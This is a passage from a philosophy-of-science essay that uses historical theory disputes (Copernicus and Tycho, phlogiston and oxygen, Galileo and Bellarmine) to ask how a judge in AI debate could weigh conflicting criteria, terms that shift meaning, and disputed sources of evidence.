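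The astronomers' dispute fits this well. Copernicus's system predicted a visible parallax only with an added assumption about how far away the stars were, so Tycho's failure to find one counted against the two together, not against the moving Earth alone. Better telescopes then let astronomers observe more. Physics also changed. Under Newton's laws, a very heavy Sun cannot circle a light Earth, so the two systems were no longer equivalent for anyone who accepted those laws, even though they still predicted the same planetary positions. Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences. For example, tides and falling bodies supported Newton's physics and, through it, a moving Earth.

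The reply shows that equivalence can end, though not that it has to. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole solar system is at rest in space or drifting through it at a steady speed, so better telescopes could not settle which is true. The later observations also did not strictly force anyone to give up Tycho's system. As the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction does not show which assumption is at fault, so a follower of Tycho could have kept the system by giving every star a small yearly motion of its own. Few astronomers wanted to do this because the extra motions would have had no purpose except to save the system, and that reason is already a judgement about simplicity.

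### Five criteria and how they conflict

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn describes five criteria he thought scientists share. A theory is accurate if its consequences agree with existing observations, and consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories. It has broad scope if its consequences reach well beyond the observations it was built to explain. It is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected, and fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or unnoticed relationships among known ones. Kuhn applies three of these criteria to Ptolemy and Copernicus, and Tycho's system is easy to add to the comparison.

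In 1600, accuracy did not clearly favour any of the three systems. Copernicus's was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, and the arithmetic above shows that Tycho's could match Copernicus's. Consistency favoured a motionless Earth, which the physics of the time relied on to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds cross the sky slowly. Tycho kept the Earth still, but in his system the path of Mars crosses the path of the Sun, so he had to give up the solid spheres that many people believed carried the planets.

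Simplicity depends on what one counts. Kuhn points out that calculating a planet's position, which was what astronomers did, took about as much work in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's. But Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain the main features of planetary motion, such as the reversals. Leaving out the Moon, Ptolemy needed eleven (two for each of the five planets and one for the Sun) and Copernicus needed six (one for each of the five planets and one for the Earth). Tycho also needed six, with the Sun's circle replacing the Earth's. Someone who thinks Copernicus's system simpler than Tycho's has to count something else, such as the number of bodies that other bodies orbit.

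The remaining criteria mostly separate Ptolemy from the other two. Kuhn judges a theory's fruitfulness partly by whether it reveals unnoticed relationships, and both Copernicus's and Tycho's systems did this by fixing the sizes of the orbits. Copernicus's system later proved far more fruitful, because Kepler and Newton built on it, but nobody in 1600 could have known that.

Kuhn argues that people who share these criteria can still rationally disagree, because each criterion is imprecise, as simplicity is here, and because the criteria conflict when people use them together. An astronomer who cared most about agreement with physics had good reason to reject Copernicus, while one who cared most about the number of circles had good reason to reject Ptolemy. Kuhn says a historian of such disputes will not find "a point at which resistance becomes illogical or unscientific". Critics accused him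 of reducing science to mob psychology. He thought they had completely misunderstood him, since both astronomers have reasons and can explain them to each other.

Differences in what words meant caused less trouble than differences in how astronomers weighed their shared criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "planet" covered the Sun but not the Earth for Ptolemy, and the Earth but not the Sun for Copernicus. Both sides could still agree on where Mars was on a given night.

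Kuhn thought the community of trained scientists should decide between theories. A community has an advantage because its members can back different theories for decades while the evidence comes in, whereas the judge of a debate has to give one verdict. Kuhn observes that Kepler would never have made the improvements that gave the Copernican system its accuracy if he had not had other reasons for putting the Sun at the centre. A judge in 1600 who rewarded only accuracy would have given nobody a reason to work on that system, which later became the most accurate.

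### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn thought there were many reasonable ways of combining the criteria and no neutral way of choosing between them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raises the more worrying possibility that there is no reasonable way at all. He starts from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 about combining voters' rankings of candidates into one overall ranking. Okasha replaces the voters with criteria and the candidates with theories. Each criterion gives a ranking of the theories, such as from simplest to least simple, and a rule has to combine these into one overall ranking from best to worst. Imprecise criteria can be handled the same way by splitting them into more precise ones. Simplicity, for example, can be split into ease of calculation and number of circles.

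Arrow's theorem says that when there are at least three theories, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an overall ranking whatever the rankings by the separate criteria are.
- **Weak Pareto:** if one theory beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
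- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always decides the overall order whenever it separates two theories.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an astronomer ranks the three systems as follows. The rankings are invented, though someone in 1600 might have defended them.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of design | Copernicus | Tycho | Ptolemy |
| Consistency with other knowledge | Tycho | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
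| Ease of use with existing tables | Ptolemy | Copernicus | Tycho |

The obvious rule, preferring whichever theory wins on more criteria, does not pick a best system here. Copernicus beats Tycho on economy and ease of use. Tycho beats Ptolemy on economy and consistency. Ptolemy beats Copernicus on consistency and ease of use, so each system beats one rival and loses to the other.

Awarding points for rank doesn't solve the problem. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, all three systems get three points. Now suppose the astronomer lowers Ptolemy to last place on consistency. Copernicus moves up to second there and leads Tycho by four points to three, although the order of Copernicus and Tycho hasn't changed on any criterion. The rule therefore breaks the independence condition. The astronomer could instead rank the systems by one criterion and use the others only to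 break ties, but that makes the criterion a dictator. Okasha takes seriously the view that accuracy should have this role. His main objection is that data contain errors, so a rule that always ranks the closer fit higher will favour complicated theories that fit the errors.

Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’*, uses the same pattern of rankings to argue that such circles need not involve a mistake, and that there may be no best theory for a while. He adds that it is hard to think of a case in the history of science where the circle lasted long, since new evidence usually changed one of the rankings.

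Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, and Okasha notes that Kuhn's own examples tend to be of this sort, including the choice between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred system. Tycho's system adds a third option to that example. AI debate usually gives the judge only two answers, so the theorem does not apply to any single verdict. But when three theories compete in a series of debates, whoever sets the order of the pairings can sometimes choose the winner without influencing the judge. With the rankings above, Ptolemy wins a tournament that starts with Copernicus against Tycho, and Copernicus wins one that starts with Tycho against Ptolemy.

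### Ways out of the theorem

Okasha's preferred way to avoid the theorem comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that rankings contain very little information. They show that Copernicus's system is more economical than Tycho's, but not by how much, or whether the gain is large compared with the loss in consistency. The rule needs both finer measurements of each criterion and some way to compare differences on one criterion with differences on another. Even a modest form of comparison can be enough. If accuracy and scope each have a natural zero, for example, one can avoid the theorem by using percentage comparisons, such as that a theory has 10% less scope than its rival but is 15% more accurate.

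Statisticians already use such comparisons when they fit curves to data. The Akaike criterion takes a measure of fit called the log-likelihood and subtracts the number of adjustable quantities in the curve's formula. A curve with a log-likelihood of −20 and two adjustable quantities scores −22. A more flexible curve fits better, with a log-likelihood of −18, but it has five adjustable quantities, so it scores −23 and ranks lower. The rule specifies exactly how much better a curve must fit to make up for a given loss of simplicity.

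No such exchange rate existed for falling stones and planetary circles. Okasha accepts that rankings may be all scientists can get in the large choices that interested Kuhn, and that richer comparisons bring back Kuhn's problem because many different rules then satisfy the conditions. Baumann also doubts that measurement always prevents cyclical preferences. Suppose theory D explains much more than E and is only slightly more complicated, and E compares with F in the same way. A scientist may reasonably ignore each small increase in complexity but object to the two combined, and so prefer D to E, E to F, and F to D. Giving each theory a single score for overall goodness would avoid this, but Baumann replies that nobody has said what this goodness is apart from the separate criteria.

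Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objects that the theorem does not apply, because a theory could not easily have been simpler than it is, whereas voters could have had different preferences. If Copernicus's system needs fewer circles than Ptolemy's, a rule for choosing between them need not cover the case in which Copernicus's needs more. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so an unrestricted rule for two criteria would have to cover more than two billion combinations of rankings. In Morreau's simple model of science, with seven theories, at most 511 combinations can arise, because new data can change how well the theories fit but not how simple they are.

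Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts the point about simplicity but not the conclusion. Arrow's theorem assumes more variety than it needs, and similar impossibility results hold for many smaller sets of combinations of rankings. Okasha said nobody had settled whether such a result holds when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, who found that an acceptable rule exists for two criteria that allow no ties, but that among any three theories, a single criterion always decides between at least one pair.

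Morreau himself found that a similar limit returns for neutral rules, which treat any two pairs of theories alike if the criteria rank them alike. He sees no reason why a rule for physics should also suit ecology, so scientists can often do without neutrality. This is harder for the designers of a debate, who would want to publish one rule and use it for many disputes. Together, those disputes can have the variety that a single dispute lacks.

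### What a judge could do

The judge could announce the weights before the debate begins. This stops a losing debater from arguing halfway through that some other criterion matters more, and lets both sides know what they have to show. The drawback is that the weights may decide which theory wins. Boyer-Kassem (2026) shows this in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, using a method that grades each theory on each criterion and compares the middle grades. He supposes that an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory good for accuracy, good for consistency and fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory good, bad and very good on the same criteria. Both have a middle grade of good, and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins.

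Nothing in astronomy could have determined whether the judge should count simplicity once or twice. Announcing the weights also gives the debaters a reason to argue over how to divide the criteria. A debater for Copernicus would want "few circles" and "few centres of motion" to count as separate criteria, each with full weight, which would double the weight of simplicity without changing the announced figure.

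A judge could instead rule on each criterion separately and give no overall verdict. These questions are much narrower, and the judge can check some of them directly, for instance by counting circles. Readers also learn where each system is strong and can apply their own weights. But this leaves the hardest part of the decision to them, and it does not produce the single winner that training needs. If the developers reward a debater for each criterion it wins and add up the rewards, they have still chosen weights, probably equal ones, without defending them. With a panel, the winner can also depend on the order in which grades are combined. In Boyer-Kassem's example, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. One theory wins if each scientist first reaches an overall grade and the panel then combines these, but the other wins if the panel first agrees on a grade for each criterion.

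The judge could also declare the question open. This would have been right for Tycho and Copernicus in 1600, at least for the planets' positions, and Laudan and Leplin's argument is a reason to add "for now". The judge could ask the debaters which observation would separate the systems and how precise it would have to be. The main drawback is delay, which in this case would have lasted more than a century. A losing debater might also always ask for this verdict, a danger familiar from the original rules of debate. The judge could refuse it unless the debater shows that both systems predict the same observations, as one can show arithmetically for the positions of Mars. It would not be enough for a debater for Ptolemy to say that the criteria conflict.

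Whether an open verdict is acceptable depends on its purpose. Boyer-Kassem argues that a teacher can present two theories and a funder can divide the money, but that a scientist deciding which theory to work on has to choose. An astronomer in 1600 could have left open whether the Earth moves, but would still have had to decide which system to spend the next ten years improving. A debate about which system to work on would depend mainly on fruitfulness, the criterion for which the judge had the least evidence.

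## Phlogiston and oxygen: the same words with different meanings

Astronomers in 1600 disagreed about whether the Earth moves, but each side knew what the other was claiming, whereas chemists in the 1780s were sometimes less sure. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier collected the same gas, which Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" and Lavoisier came to call "oxygen". Each name was based on a theory that the other man rejected. Even words they shared, such as "metal" and "water", played different roles in the two theories. A judge would have to work out whether the two men were contradicting each other before deciding which was right.

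### Two chemistries

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl coined the word "phlogiston" from the Greek for "combustible". In his theory, things burn because they contain phlogiston, which escapes as they burn. Metals contain it too, and lose it when they turn into a dull powder called a calx, such as rust. Charcoal is full of phlogiston, so heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes how Priestley used the theory to explain why a flame in a closed vessel often goes out before it has used up its fuel. The air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and when it is full the burning stops.

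In Lavoisier's theory, a metal becomes a calx by combining with oxygen from the air, and charcoal restores the metal by taking the oxygen away. The metal is therefore a simple substance and its calx a compound, whereas for Stahl the metal was the compound. Lavoisier also thought the heat of a fire came from caloric, a weightless fluid stored in oxygen gas. Chang points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that caloric was no more observable than phlogiston.

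### Does a burning metal release something or take something up?

Suppose Alice and Bob debate this question in 1785, before a judge who can consult laboratory records but knows no later chemistry. Alice defends Lavoisier and Bob defends phlogiston.

Alice first argues that metals get heavier when they turn into calx. *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) credits Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau with showing in 1772 that this happens with metals in general. Two years later Lavoisier found that in a closed vessel the gain roughly equals the weight of the air that the metal absorbs. Bob can accept all of this and still say that the metal loses phlogiston, because it also absorbs something from the air, just as someone who takes off a hat and puts on an overcoat gets heavier. Most phlogiston theorists gave this reply, though a few suggested, less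 sensibly, that phlogiston had negative weight.

Alice then turns to the red calx of mercury, which becomes mercury again when heated without charcoal. It also gives off a gas, which Priestley collected in August 1774 and found to be four or five times better than ordinary air by his test of air quality. If the calx is mercury without its phlogiston, she asks, where did it get the phlogiston to turn back into mercury? Bob answers, as Priestley did, that the calx took it from the surrounding air, which then had room for more phlogiston, so things burned very well in it.

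Bob can cite an experiment too. In 1783 Priestley heated lead calx in "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which he took to be phlogiston itself. The gas disappeared and lead appeared, as the phlogiston theory predicted. Alice can reply that the hydrogen must have taken oxygen from the calx and become water. Henry Cavendish had recently produced water by exploding inflammable air with dephlogisticated air, and Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two. When Priestley repeated his experiment over mercury instead of water, water did appear.

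Bob's best reply is a revised theory that Cavendish published in 1784. He kept water as an element and treated inflammable air as water with extra phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air as water short of phlogiston. If W is water, P is phlogiston and M is a metal with its phlogiston, then, ignoring quantities, the two gases are W + P and W − P, and a calx is M − P + W.

| Experiment | Cavendish's account | Lavoisier's account |
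|---|---|---|
| Burning a metal | M + (W − P) → M − P + W | metal + oxygen → calx |
| Heating mercury calx | M − P + W → M + (W − P) | calx → mercury + oxygen |
| Exploding the two gases | (W + P) + (W − P) → water | hydrogen + oxygen → water |
| Heating lead calx in inflammable air | (M − P + W) + (W + P) → M + water | calx + hydrogen → lead + water |

Every line balances on both accounts. Cavendish saw this and wrote that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which account was true, and he stayed with phlogiston.

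Some of the remaining disagreement was about plain facts. Priestley held that a careful experimenter who turned a calx back into metal would always find some "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide. Lavoisier blamed any fixed air on contaminated materials. A judge could ask for purer materials, but each side might decide whether they were pure by looking at the result. Kusch treats this as a case of the experimenters' regress, in which people need the right result to tell whether an experiment was done properly, but need a proper experiment to find the right result. A similar dispute followed in 1785, when Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings to show that water splits into two gases. He reported that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 of hydrogen. Opponents wrongly doubted that water is a compound, but they were right to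 doubt the precision of his figures, since the true values are about 0.89 and 0.11.

At least some people could break the circle. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan defended a version of the phlogiston theory in which calxes had to contain fixed air. He gave it up in 1791 because he knew of no decisive experiment showing that phlogiston and dephlogisticated air combined to form fixed air.

The sides also differed over what a theory had to explain. Phlogiston theorists said metals are alike because phlogiston gives them their metallic properties. Lavoisier listed metals as separate simple substances and had no explanation for their likeness. His followers expected an account of a reaction to make the weights add up, which mattered less to someone who thought of phlogiston as a source of properties. Bob could fairly complain that Alice was ignoring why metals are alike, which chemistry ought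 to explain, and Alice could reply that chemists weren't yet able to explain it.

### The argument from meaning

Bob says that a burning metal releases phlogiston, and Alice says that it takes up oxygen. The two claims are compatible, and many phlogiston theorists came to believe that metals both lose phlogiston and absorb part of the air. The judge might try to reconcile the two sides by replacing "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" wherever Bob uses it. Cavendish's claim that dephlogisticated air is water short of phlogiston then becomes the claim that oxygen is water short of phlogiston. Alice finds this absurd, because she thinks water contains oxygen. But she can't use Bob's term either, because she doesn't believe that anyone has ever removed phlogiston from anything.

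Feyerabend held that incommensurable theories can't contradict each other because a theory's principles help determine what its words mean. When scientists adopt a new theory that contradicts those principles, they give up the old meanings along with the principles. If that happened in chemistry, it would be a serious problem for AI debate, where an honest debater wins by showing that something the opponent said is false.

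According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend held that the new theory implies that the things the old one described do not exist, so both theories cannot be true. He also allowed that one person could use both sets of concepts on different occasions, as long as they did not mix them in a single argument. Debaters would find it hard not to mix them, because each has to quote the other.

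It isn't clear how far this applies to the chemists. Chang thinks it debatable whether they meant significantly different things by their words, as opposed to disagreeing about problems and standards. They could certainly argue with each other. Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated Kirwan's 1787 book on phlogiston into French, and her husband and his colleagues answered it chapter by chapter. Kirwan understood enough of the new chemistry to be persuaded by it.

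### Davidson, reference and Kitcher

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues against the idea that two groups could think in ways that no translation connects. If we could translate nothing a creature uttered, we would have no good reason to believe it was speaking, because recognising speech means working out what the speaker believes and intends, and we can't do that without translating. Davidson also notes that people who describe untranslatable ways of thinking do so in their own language. Kuhn, for example, describes the science before a revolution in the language used after it. Davidson argues that talk of different points of view makes sense only if there is a common map on which to place them.

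That argument rules out a total failure of translation, but nobody would claim there was one between chemists who all talked about candles and glass in the same way. For partial failures, Davidson relies on a principle of charity, that we can interpret people only if we assume that most of what they believe is true. If Priestley says that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air, and a candle does burn brightly in the gas he collected, we should take him to be talking about that gas. We could say that he had a different concept of the gas, or that he had the same concept and some false beliefs. Davidson thinks no evidence could force us to choose the first description. The principle is useful for a judge, who could start by assuming that the debaters mostly agree and then look for the sentences that still don't fit.

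Other philosophers accept that meaning changes but argue that reference stays fixed. On the theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a word like "water" refers to the stuff people were naming when they introduced it, whatever they later believe about it. Priestley introduced "dephlogisticated air" for the gas in his apparatus. That gas was oxygen, so he and Lavoisier were making contradictory claims about the same gas.

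This works for any substance that can be collected in a jar, but nobody ever collected phlogiston. The word refers to nothing if it means whatever escapes from a burning metal, but if it means whatever makes things burn, it arguably refers to oxygen, and Lavoisier was then wrong to say that phlogiston doesn't exist. Bob's verbs are easier to translate than the noun "phlogiston", because "losing phlogiston" nearly always corresponds to "combining with oxygen". *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory got part of the causal structure of the world right, and that some of its central terms can be taken to refer to something real. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, likewise find that much of its structure survived in the oxygen theory.

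Philip Kitcher proposed that what a term refers to can vary from one use to the next, depending on what the speaker means to talk about. Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to nothing when he theorised about what remains of air after it loses its phlogiston, but it referred to oxygen when he reported breathing the gas he had made. On this account, a judge could assess each of Bob's statements separately, accepting his reports of experiments while rejecting his theory of them.

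It is hard to decide when Bob's term refers to oxygen and when it refers to nothing. Bob might say that dephlogisticated air comes off mercury calx because the calx has drawn phlogiston out of the surrounding air, which both reports an observation and explains it with his theory. A judge who takes the term to refer to oxygen whenever that makes the sentence true is using Alice's chemistry to interpret Bob's. Bob could challenge Alice's term too. "Oxygen" means "acid-former", because Lavoisier thought it was the essence of acidity, but hydrochloric acid contains none. If Bob's term refers to nothing because phlogiston doesn't exist, Alice's could be said to refer to nothing because no single substance makes all acids acidic. Lavoisier's ally Claude-Louis Berthollet accepted that the name might be wrong, but said that chemists need not depend too closely on the etymology of words from dead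 languages. A judge who accepts this defence of "oxygen" should also accept it for "dephlogisticated air".

### Learning both languages

In his later work Kuhn agreed that people can understand an unfamiliar theory, but denied that they do it by translating. *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes what happens when a historian reads an old scientific text. Most of it makes sense, but some passages look like nonsense until the historian notices that a few connected words were used differently. For example, the word in Aristotle usually translated as "motion" covers any change from one state to another, including growth. Translation fails only locally, and it fails for groups of words because people learn those words together. A student learns Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight" from worked examples and laws that use all three, with hardly any definitions. Anyone willing to make the effort can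 learn an older group of words in the same way and become bilingual.

Kuhn thought that a bilingual still can't translate everything, because kinds within one vocabulary don't overlap unless one includes the other. For example, no dog is a cat, but every dog is an animal. Stahl classed iron as a compound, and Lavoisier classed it as a simple substance. Adding Stahl's classes to Lavoisier's would put iron in two classes that exclude each other, so a bilingual chemist has to keep the vocabularies apart. Kuhn had a similar objection to the Kripke–Putnam theory of reference. He thought that naming something fixes a word's reference only until the next revolution, when scientists rename a whole group of things at once.

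Many readers took Kuhn's later, local version of incommensurability as a retreat from what he said in 1962. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was local from the start. Either way, the later version is much less of a problem for AI debate, because a judge who cannot translate "phlogiston" can still learn to use the word.

### Scoring the theories by computer

Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, tried to settle such comparisons with a program called ECHO. Each piece of evidence and each hypothesis is a unit in a network. Links between a hypothesis and whatever it explains raise activation, and links between contradictory statements lower it. Evidence also gets some activation of its own. The program passes activation around the network until the values stop changing, then accepts the hypotheses with high values. A hypothesis does well if it explains a lot, needs few assumptions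 and resembles other successful explanations.

The input for the chemists followed Lavoisier's own argument against phlogiston. It contained eight pieces of evidence, such as the gain in weight, and six hypotheses for each side. In that input, the oxygen theory explained seven of the eight pieces of evidence and the phlogiston theory explained three. ECHO accepted the oxygen theory and rejected the phlogiston theory.

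That result depends heavily on the input. The list did not credit phlogiston with explaining the gain in weight, which is fair to Stahl but not to Cavendish. It treated losing phlogiston and taking up oxygen as contradictory, although many phlogiston theorists accepted versions of both. It also included as evidence Lavoisier's claim that things burn only in "pure air", his earlier name for oxygen. But by 1790 the German chemist Johann Westrumb had shown that many substances burn in chlorine. If the input had encoded Cavendish's argument instead, with the similarity among metals as evidence, the result would have been much closer.

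Mangan and Palmer (1989), in *New science for old*, objected that ECHO's principles of explanation stay outside the network, so no evidence can change them. They compared the principles to "a paradigm that cannot shift" and suggested representing them as units in the network, so that the program could learn from experience which kinds of explanation work. Thagard replied that they exaggerated how much such principles have changed over history. He may be right, but the principles are only part of the problem, because somebody still has to decide what explains what. In a debate, the two sides could argue over each line of the input, and the judge could rerun the program to see which lines change the winner.

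### Did chemists drop phlogiston too soon?

Chang argues that the evidence did not force chemists to switch from phlogiston to oxygen. Lavoisier's system also had serious problems. His theory of acids was wrong, and his theory of heat could not explain gunpowder, which burns without air and contains its oxygen in solid form. Chemists had no agreed way to weigh each theory's successes and failures. Chang also denies that nearly everyone converted. He lists 24 chemists and other natural philosophers who resisted, hesitated or later turned against Lavoisier's system. The list slightly overstates the resistance, since three of them died before Lavoisier published his textbook in 1789.

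Kusch reports that Chang later went further and concluded that chemistry would have gained from keeping both systems. Some chemists did use both, with oxygen accounting for weights and phlogiston for what we would call energy. Others suspected a link between phlogiston and electricity. After the invention of the battery, Johann Wilhelm Ritter proposed that hydrogen is water combined with negative electricity and oxygen is water combined with positive electricity. If phlogiston is negative electricity, this is almost exactly Cavendish's theory. Ritter's proposal was wrong about water, but it connected burning with electricity, as modern chemistry does.

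Kusch objects that phlogiston theorists never had a single system to preserve. He adds that chemists had good reasons to trust Lavoisier's work, even when they couldn't check it. Blumenthal and Ladyman compare the theories topic by topic and find that by 1790–91 the evidence overwhelmingly favoured Lavoisier. They insist on comparing whole theories. For example, Cavendish's account of water looks good on its own, but it was inconsistent with his account of acids, and other phlogiston theorists rejected it. Chang answers the charge of disunity by arguing that people don't have to give up a belief just because others hold a different version of it.

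The objection about acids is harder to answer, and it counts against the strongest version of Bob's case. A judge in 1785 could reasonably have left the question open, but a judge in 1791 should have ruled for Alice. That verdict would not have settled whether a few chemists should keep working with phlogiston, because a theory can be mostly false and still suggest good experiments.

### What a judge would need

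A debate usually ends in a narrow question for the judge, and someone has to word it. The chemists knew how much wording mattered. In 1787 Lavoisier and his allies published a new set of chemical names based on his theory. This annoyed the physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg because the names made people choose a side before there was enough evidence. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel to write "radiant heat" instead of "caloric", so that he would not seem to endorse a theory he had probably never examined. Herschel agreed that the new phrase expressed exactly what he meant.

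The rules of a debate could require the same care. Each debater would have to define any disputed term in words that the other side accepts, and the opponent could challenge the definition. Alice could define "oxygen" as the gas that comes off heated mercury calx. If she defined it as the part of the air that metals combine with, Bob should object, because that is what she has to prove. Similarly, Bob could not define "phlogiston" as what metals lose when they burn, but he could define it as the substance, if there is one, that metals lose as they turn into calx. The judge can then see that the debaters disagree about whether the metal loses something as well as gaining something. Weighing won't settle this if phlogiston weighs almost nothing, and Stahl said that nobody could collect it. The judge should ask Bob what else would look different if phlogiston didn't exist.

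A losing debater could waste time by challenging every word, so the judge could allow a challenge only if the opponent's preferred wording might change the verdict. A more basic limit is that, if Kuhn is right, no short gloss can convey words that people learn as a group. The judge would have to learn both vocabularies, and the debaters could test whether it had. They might describe passing steam through a hot iron gun barrel and ask the judge what happens according to each theory. In Lavoisier's, the iron takes oxygen from the steam and leaves hydrogen. In Cavendish's, the iron gives its phlogiston to some of the water, which becomes inflammable air. Each debater would grade the answer for their own theory. A language model trained on both literatures might pass easily, and would then understand both cases. It would still have to decide whether explaining why metals are alike matters more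 than making the weights add up.

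## Galileo and Bellarmine: disagreement over which sources count as evidence

Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about what their experiments showed, but neither would have treated the Bible as evidence about whether a metal contains phlogiston. When Galileo Galilei and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine disagreed in 1615 about whether the Earth moves, the Bible was one of the sources in dispute. Galileo expected astronomers to settle the question by observation and reasoning, while Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, thought inspired readers of Scripture had already settled it.

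### What Galileo saw, and why people doubted it

In 1610 Galileo published his first telescope observations, including mountains on the Moon, many stars too faint for the naked eye, and four moons circling Jupiter. Later that year he found that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as our Moon does. In the usual version of Ptolemy's system, Venus never passes behind the Sun, so it could never look nearly full from Earth. The phases made sense if Venus circles the Sun, as both Copernicus and Tycho held, but they couldn't show whether the Earth moves.

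People could use these observations as evidence only if they trusted the telescope. Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that in 1610 they had little reason to. They could check what it showed of a distant tower by walking over to the tower, but they had no such check for Jupiter. Followers of Aristotle also held that the heavens consist of a different substance from anything on Earth, so the telescope's success with towers was weak evidence that it worked for planets. Galileo had no adequate theory of how his lenses worked. After Galileo demonstrated the telescope in Bologna in April 1610, Martin Horky, an assistant to the local astronomer, wrote that it worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, where it showed some stars double.

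Feyerabend also discusses the apparent size of Mars. If Copernicus was right, Mars should look about sixty times as large when it is nearest as when it is farthest, but to the naked eye it seems to grow only four or five times. Through a telescope, the change was about what Copernicus's system required. This supports Copernicus only if the telescope is more reliable than the eye, and Feyerabend thought a main reason for believing that was the telescope's agreement with Copernicus. He thought Galileo won partly through skilful propaganda. Fuller, in *Galileo’s Truth*, describes Feyerabend's Galileo as someone who broke the established rules of inquiry for a "higher truth" that Newton and his successors later realised. A judge in 1615 could not have used that defence, because it depends on later work.

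Feyerabend describes the first few months fairly, but the doubts about the telescope soon faded. A flawed lens would have put spots beside every bright object, whereas Galileo saw his four moons only beside Jupiter. They also moved in a regular pattern, and other people saw them through other telescopes. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, report that Bellarmine looked through a telescope and consulted the astronomers at the Collegio Romano, the Jesuits' college in Rome. They confirmed the main observations in 1611, although the eldest of them, Christoph Clavius, suspected that the Moon had denser and thinner patches instead of mountains. By 1615 Bellarmine accepted the phases of Venus and astronomers' interpretation of them, but he disagreed with Galileo about what they proved about the Earth.

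### Bellarmine's letter

In early 1615 a Carmelite friar, Paolo Antonio Foscarini, argued in print that Copernicus's system was compatible with the Bible, and sent his work to Bellarmine. Galileo was already in some trouble. In *Nature, Faith, and the Judge of Faith*, Motta describes a dossier that reached the authorities in Rome that February and accused Galileo's followers of holding that Scripture should come last in questions about nature.

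Bellarmine replied to Foscarini in April 1615, in the *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo’s Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*. He accepted that mathematicians could suppose that the Earth moves if that helped them calculate. Most astronomers of the previous century would have found this reasonable, because they doubted that anyone could pick out the true system. But he called it "a very dangerous thing" to say that the Earth really moves, because that would make Scripture false. The Council of Trent had forbidden interpretations that went against the consensus of the Holy Fathers, the early Christian writers the Church regarded as authorities, and the Fathers took the passages about the Sun's motion literally. Bellarmine anticipated the objection that astronomy is not a matter of faith, and answered that anything in Scripture is a matter of faith because of who is speaking. He wrote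 that it would be heresy to deny that Abraham had two children, just as it would be to deny the virgin birth.

Bellarmine then conceded that if there were a true demonstration that the Earth circles the Sun, interpreters would have to reread the passages with great care and admit that they had not understood them, rather than call a proven fact false. But he would not believe in such a demonstration until someone showed it to him. He did not think it enough to show that a moving Earth would account for the appearances, and "in case of doubt" he held that one had to keep to the Fathers' reading. He had two reasons to expect that no demonstration would come. First, Solomon, who had his wisdom from God, wrote that the Sun rises and hurries back to its place, and he was unlikely to have affirmed something that could be proved false. Second, a passenger who sees the shore recede knows that the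 ship is moving and corrects the mistake, but Bellarmine thought people had no such mistake to correct about the Sun, because they clearly experience that the Earth stands still.

Galileo gave his view most fully in a letter to Christina, the Grand Duchess of Tuscany, that same year. He did not claim to have a demonstration. He agreed that the Bible cannot be false, but argued that readers can misunderstand it, so he thought it imprudent to tie Scripture to any claim about nature that observation and reasoning might one day refute. He would defer to the accepted reading of Scripture on questions beyond human powers, such as whether the stars are alive.

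In early 1616 the Roman Inquisition declared the idea that the Sun sits motionless at the centre of the world "foolish and absurd in philosophy, and formally heretical". A week later the Church's censors suspended Copernicus's book until someone corrected it.

### Rorty and Boghossian

Richard Rorty asked in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) what makes Scripture a bad source of evidence about the heavens. A modern reader will probably say that science and religion are separate subjects. Rorty replied that people draw this line where they do because Galileo won, so they can't use it to prove that he deserved to win. His position is a form of relativism about evidence, the view that a belief is justified only relative to some set of standards, and that no set is correct in itself.

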